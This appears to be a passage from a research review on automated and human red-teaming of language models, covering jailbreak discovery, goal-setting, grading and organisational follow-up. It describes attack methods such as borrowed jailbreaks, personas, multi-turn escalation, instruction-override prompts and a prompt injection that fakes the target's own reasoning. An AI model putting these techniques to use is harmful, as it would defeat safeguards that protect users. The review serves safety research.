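People take most of their jailbreaks from others, and attacker models rely on existing attacks even more. AutoRedTeamer searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaking, scores them for novelty and reported success, and turns the promising attacks into code. It tests each one on a few requests and revises those that succeed less than 30% of the time. This saves people from adding the attacks by hand, but AutoRedTeamer still depends on them to discover the attacks and write the papers.

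On Llama 3.1 70B, the machine-proposed library did slightly better than the human-devised one. It is hard to say how much the program contributed, because the machine-proposed library includes attacks that the program took from papers written by people. The human-devised library also includes PAIR, which relies on a language model.

Among individual attacks, the best human-written prompt succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the best machine-proposed attack with a published score. The program also found a useful combination of two existing human-devised attacks, which succeeded 83% of the time, slightly more than the full system's 82%.

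In other attackers, the borrowing is harder to see. Panfilov and colleagues note that the instructions for such attackers usually contain examples that people selected. Some of the strategies in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also came from the starting examples. Its attacker, a small model (Qwen3-8B), sometimes wrote prompts in other languages. The researchers had not specifically trained it to do this, but one of the starting examples had suggested it. Someone who read only the transcripts could easily have thought the strategy originated with the model.

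An attacker model's original training data may also include thousands of human jailbreaks. Developers seldom publish this data in full, so it is hard to rule out that an attacker with no examples in its instructions is repeating text from an old forum post.

### Devising a new strategy

Panfilov and colleagues claim that some strategies people discovered "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines". Their examples are attacks over several turns, phrasing a request in the past tense, and splitting it into pieces. The claim comes from their review of earlier research, and they did not test it.

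Later attacker models have used some of these strategies, but that doesn't refute the claim. Hagendorff and colleagues told their attackers to use several turns, and AutoRedTeamer got its past-tense attack from a paper. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to check whether a model trained only on data from before a strategy was discovered could find it without hints.

Hagendorff's attackers showed little creativity beyond the strategies in their instructions. The researchers may have missed some new strategies, because they labelled each message separately and couldn't identify strategies that developed over several turns. The AutoRedTeamer paper lists 13 attacks that the software added to the library, and describes only two as novel. One relies on obscure cultural references and is the attack with the 48% success rate. The other disguises a request as a puzzle and has no published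 score of its own. Hobbyists had been disguising requests in codes for years, so the puzzle attack is at most a new version of that technique.

GPT-Red is better evidence that attacker models can invent attacks. Early in training, it mostly used prompts telling the target to ignore its instructions, which people had been doing since 2022. Later it learned to plant text that looked like the target's own reasoning, and the target treated that text as its own earlier conclusion. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, though other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time.

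The strategy also worked against GPT-5.1, which resisted only 5.2% of these attacks in OpenAI's test of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

GPT-Red found a strong strategy at about the same time as experts did, but it needed a lot of help from OpenAI, which chose its goals, built its training environments, and rewarded it for successful attacks. The strategy was also for prompt injection, and GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find types of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

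Automated attackers can also find attacks that people miss. Gradient attacks produce odd strings that are new and often effective, and Panfilov and colleagues note that human red-teamers often fail to discover such inputs. Evidence that automated attackers can invent the kinds of attacks people do is still limited.

The confidence ratings in the table refer to how well the evidence shows that attacker models both reproduce a behaviour and benefit from it.

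| Behaviour | Human evidence | Machine evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a reply | Inie and colleagues' interviewees based theories on refusals, but nobody measured the benefit | Revising an attack after each reply beat separate attempts in Wallace and colleagues' test | High |
| Adopting a persona | Four in five of the online prompts that Yu and colleagues collected relied on pretending | GPT-Red posed as an administrator, and pretexts were common in Hagendorff and colleagues' transcripts; neither study measured the effect | High for the behaviour, low for its benefit |
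| Escalating over several turns | More than 90% of successful attacks by Scale AI's red-teamers took several turns | Extra turns helped trained attackers; Crescendo did worse overall than single-turn methods in Panfilov and colleagues' study | Moderate, and only for capable attackers |
| Abandoning a failed approach | One of Scale AI's red-teamers switched methods to suit the defence | *AutoRedTeamer* reports much better results when a model chose the attacks than when chance did | Moderate |
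| Remembering what worked | The best contest players reused attacks in many scenarios | Memory raised AutoRedTeamer's success rate on GPT-4o from 43% to 69% | Moderate to high, from one target |
| Borrowing from others | 41 of Yu and colleagues' 46 self-rated experts imitated existing jailbreaks | Adding attacks from papers and other machine proposals raised AutoRedTeamer's success rate from 75% to 82% | High for the behaviour, moderate for its benefit |
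| Devising a new strategy | Novices in Yu and colleagues' study used a pretext that the researchers had not seen online | GPT-Red found a strong new form of prompt injection; AutoRedTeamer's developers describe two of its attacks as novel | Moderate for prompt injection, low for jailbreaks |

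## Whether choosing targets and judging success need a person

An attack program needs a goal and a way to tell whether an attack has succeeded. In most experiments on automated attacks, people supply both. OpenAI chose GPT-Red's goals, for example, and researchers who use HarmBench take their harmful requests from a list that other people wrote. Hobbyists set their own goals and sometimes change them halfway through a conversation. If programs can't choose goals and judge success, people will still have a role in jailbreaking even after programs write better prompts than people do.

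### Where the goals come from

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked their 22 practitioners how they had chosen the risks in their collections of attack prompts. Ten had reused existing collections. Some had found little else available at the time, and one wanted to use the same data as earlier papers so that he could compare his results fairly with theirs.

People who reuse a collection usually adopt its definition of harm. Two practitioners took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of 500, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 kinds of harm. They rarely questioned these categories. The practitioner who used BeaverTails found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions it listed were rewordings of the same few. Another practitioner removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them, so two papers that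 report results on HarmBench may not have tested the same requests.

Practitioners who built their own collections had to choose the risks themselves. One team asked people about stigmas and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. One researcher fixed 22 categories before testing began. Another read real conversations between users and a chatbot and sorted the risks he found into six types. A fixed list makes it easier to check that the tests cover everything on it, but it can miss unexpected harms. Sorting conversations afterwards can catch those harms, but it depends more on the researcher's interpretation.

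Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, and two as a classification task. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues link the search view to training in reinforcement learning. But only four described their background as machine learning or reinforcement learning, while fourteen named language models or language processing. The search view may be the usual one in this field, whatever people studied.

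Testers at companies often have no say in the goal. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for a social media company, checking a bot that comments on users' posts. Each of the four people on his team monitored a different list of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists. Another participant tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them.

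A program could do most of this second job, since the list supplies the goal and a simple text search can check the result. People made the important decisions when they compiled the list. The testers did not always have a clear purpose of their own. When the researchers asked the testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers included teenagers, people who are easily misled, and "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform.

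### What happens when only the instructions change

Feffer and colleagues tested how much these human choices affect automated results. Their review of 228 exercises and methods found that instructions to red-teamers vary in thirteen ways, including their length, how precisely they name a risk, and whether they give examples or define harm. The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they changed the instructions and kept the attacker and its method the same:

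1. They took five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. The lowest level named the general harm, the middle level a narrower type, and the highest level added one specific request. This produced 45 versions.
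3. For each version, the same model wrote 100 attack prompts and refined them over several rounds using PAIR. The targets were five open models.
4. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

Some replies failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse.

| Property of the instructions | Version | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
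|---|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | General harm | 18.3 |
| | Narrower type | 16.1 |
| | Specific request | 17.3 |
| Length | Short | 18.0 |
| | Medium | 14.9 |
| | Long | 19.2 |
| Examples | Included | 21.7 |
| | Not included | 14.4 |
| Definition of harm | Included | 15.1 |
| | Not included | 18.7 |

Attacks at the middle level of detail succeeded least often overall, but only because of the results for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the level of detail increased. On GLM-5.2, the largest target model, attacks on the general theme of physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% at the two more detailed levels. The researchers think that explicitly naming a dangerous subject triggers refusals that broader prompts avoid.

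Another possible explanation is that a broad instruction lets the attacker model choose milder requests, which count as much towards the success rate as more harmful ones. The highest level also had only one request for each kind of harm, so a different request might have produced a different pattern. For loss of autonomy, the request was for a long passage from a copyrighted novel, which is not very typical of the category.

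Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for other differences. They suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to draw on its training, long ones give it useful context, and medium ones do neither.

The results for examples and definitions are less reliable, because the researchers did not add or remove these. Two of the five original sets had examples and two had definitions, so anything else unusual about those sets could have caused the difference. Meta's instructions, for instance, define several kinds of offensive language and give no examples, but they also tell people to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep each message to 30 words. These limits could weaken an attack whether or not the instructions defined harm. The researchers acknowledge this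 kind of problem.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

But the five targets were all open models, and a wider range of models would probably have differed more. Hagendorff's attackers, for example, did far better against DeepSeek-V3 than against Claude 4 Sonnet. The four properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the kind of harm, the source of the instructions and the target model raised this to about 10%. The main patterns still held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as a target.

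The researchers argue that people therefore still shape automated red-teaming. Somebody decides which harms the instructions mention, and an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms that weren't tested for. The instructions may partly explain why an exercise finds few problems, so the researchers want organisations to publish the instructions or at least describe them.

This is convincing about coverage, but the experiment does not show how human red-teamers respond to instructions, because all the attackers were language models. Language models can be sensitive even to the formatting of a prompt. A person might skim a definition that changes a model's behaviour, or ignore the suggested topics and follow their own curiosity. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with human participants.

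### Handing the goals to a model

In the same experiment, a model did part of the goal-setting. GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote the instructions and came up with the individual requests, while people supplied the kinds of harm, the specific examples and the original texts. A more capable model could presumably draft those as well.

Many automated methods don't need a written goal. The review by Feffer and colleagues lists about 40 whose attackers learn what to look for only indirectly, from example data or classifier scores. For example, a developer can give such a program a classifier for offensive text and let it find its own ways to elicit that text.

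The classifier still reflects what its makers considered offensive. One of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used a classifier from Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project and said he had inherited its definition of toxicity. That project dates from 2021, and its instructions to crowdworkers are one of the five sets used in the simulations. An attacker trained with this classifier would therefore learn a 2021 definition of offensiveness, even if nobody gave it written instructions.

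A model could also propose a new standard, and it might well list more risks than a small team of computer scientists would. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. But people can reasonably disagree about what a model should refuse. One practitioner was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A more capable model could explain both laws, but someone would still have to decide which one the product should follow. The main reason to keep a person in this role is that someone has to be responsible for the decision, even if models were better at thinking of risks.

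### Deciding whether an attack has worked

A program can easily check whether a secret appears in a reply, as on Crucible, but with most jailbreaks somebody has to decide whether the answer is harmful.

The practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model may begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, or mix harmful and harmless material in one reply. It may also respond to a request for bomb-making instructions with something inaccurate or fictional, which breaks the developer's rule but would not help anyone build a bomb. Two practitioners could not tell whether reproducing a pop song's lyrics should count as a copyright violation. Another said only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

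Still, most large projects have to automate the grading. One practitioner had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Another used a grader that looked for harmful words, a published grader based on a language model called StrongREJECT, and a grader he had built himself. The word-based grader produced many false positives and false negatives, and he complained that language models sometimes gave the same prompt different scores. Another practitioner worried that researchers adopt such graders without first testing them on the task.

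Most of the 22 practitioners trusted human judgement more than a machine's, but only eight reported using human graders. Most had no particular criteria for choosing the graders, who were often students or colleagues. One practitioner hired anonymous workers online and acknowledged that they might rush to earn money faster. Human grading can therefore be much less careful than the expert judgement people have in mind when they compare humans with machines.

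These are opinions, and the measurements are more mixed. In the Scale AI study, GPT-4o confirmed about nine in ten of the successes that human reviewers had approved, but that doesn't show how often it would count a failure as a success. Ganguli and colleagues found that people also disagreed with one another when several of them rated the same conversations, so an automated grader that often disagrees with one person may be no worse than a second person.

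High agreement can also be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are real successes, and a grader catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the failures, or about 20 replies. It agrees with a perfect judge on almost 98% of the replies, yet more than half of the successes it reports are false. A researcher using its count would report an attack success rate of 3.8% instead of the true 2%.

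The same grader would still be very useful to someone looking for weaknesses. That person could check the 38 flagged replies and ignore the other 962, but would miss two real successes.

Grading errors also affect the results of Feffer and colleagues, who relied on one grader for all their numbers. They say a different grader might have produced completely different success rates. Comparisons between instructions are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the grader made similar mistakes on every instruction.

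Grading by hand can also harm the people who do it. Ren and colleagues describe red-teamers who spend long periods labelling violent or pornographic output, mostly without psychological support from their employers. At one company, managers gradually moved the work on pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. One participant pointed out that automated graders could spare people this work, but only after people have labelled the harmful material used to train the graders.

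### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Finding a problem protects people only if someone then decides to fix it. Ren and colleagues found that organisations often discourage red-teamers from finding serious problems. Eleven participants said testing usually began after the software was finished, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious flaw could mean expensive changes and a delay.

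One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team attacked weather software that used AI and created false disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might make good social media publicity. The team also got in through a back door and paused the weather sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. This was partly ordinary hacking, but a red-teamer who found a serious jailbreak could face the same reaction.

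The testers were often in a weak position to object. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior defending engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant on safety. Her reasoning was that regulators would go after the worst offender, while the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

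One participant said that red-teamers who worked closely with developers and knew how they had trained a model looked for faults where they expected that training to have left them, and became less creative. A program given no information about the company might avoid this bias.

The accounts come from 17 people in one country, most of whom worked on the attacking side. Managers might have described the same events differently. The interviews show what kinds of pressure red-teamers can face, but not how common those pressures are.

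Automation could remove some of the pressure because a boss can't intimidate a program, though a boss can still turn it off or ignore its report. Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools might help red-teamers present their findings as legitimate. But 11 of the 15 participants in the main round of interviews had high hopes for such tools and did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. These complaints are about older tools, so they are weak evidence about an attacker like GPT-Red.

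Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming is only for show unless the organisation records the problems, ranks them, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. They present this as good practice and do not test it. They also accept that an organisation need not fix every risk its red team finds, so someone has to choose which ones to leave.

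A company can also automate much of the repair work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but it had already decided to fix whatever GPT-Red found. A better attack program would probably have angered the managers of the weather project sooner, because they did not want to fix the problems that were found.
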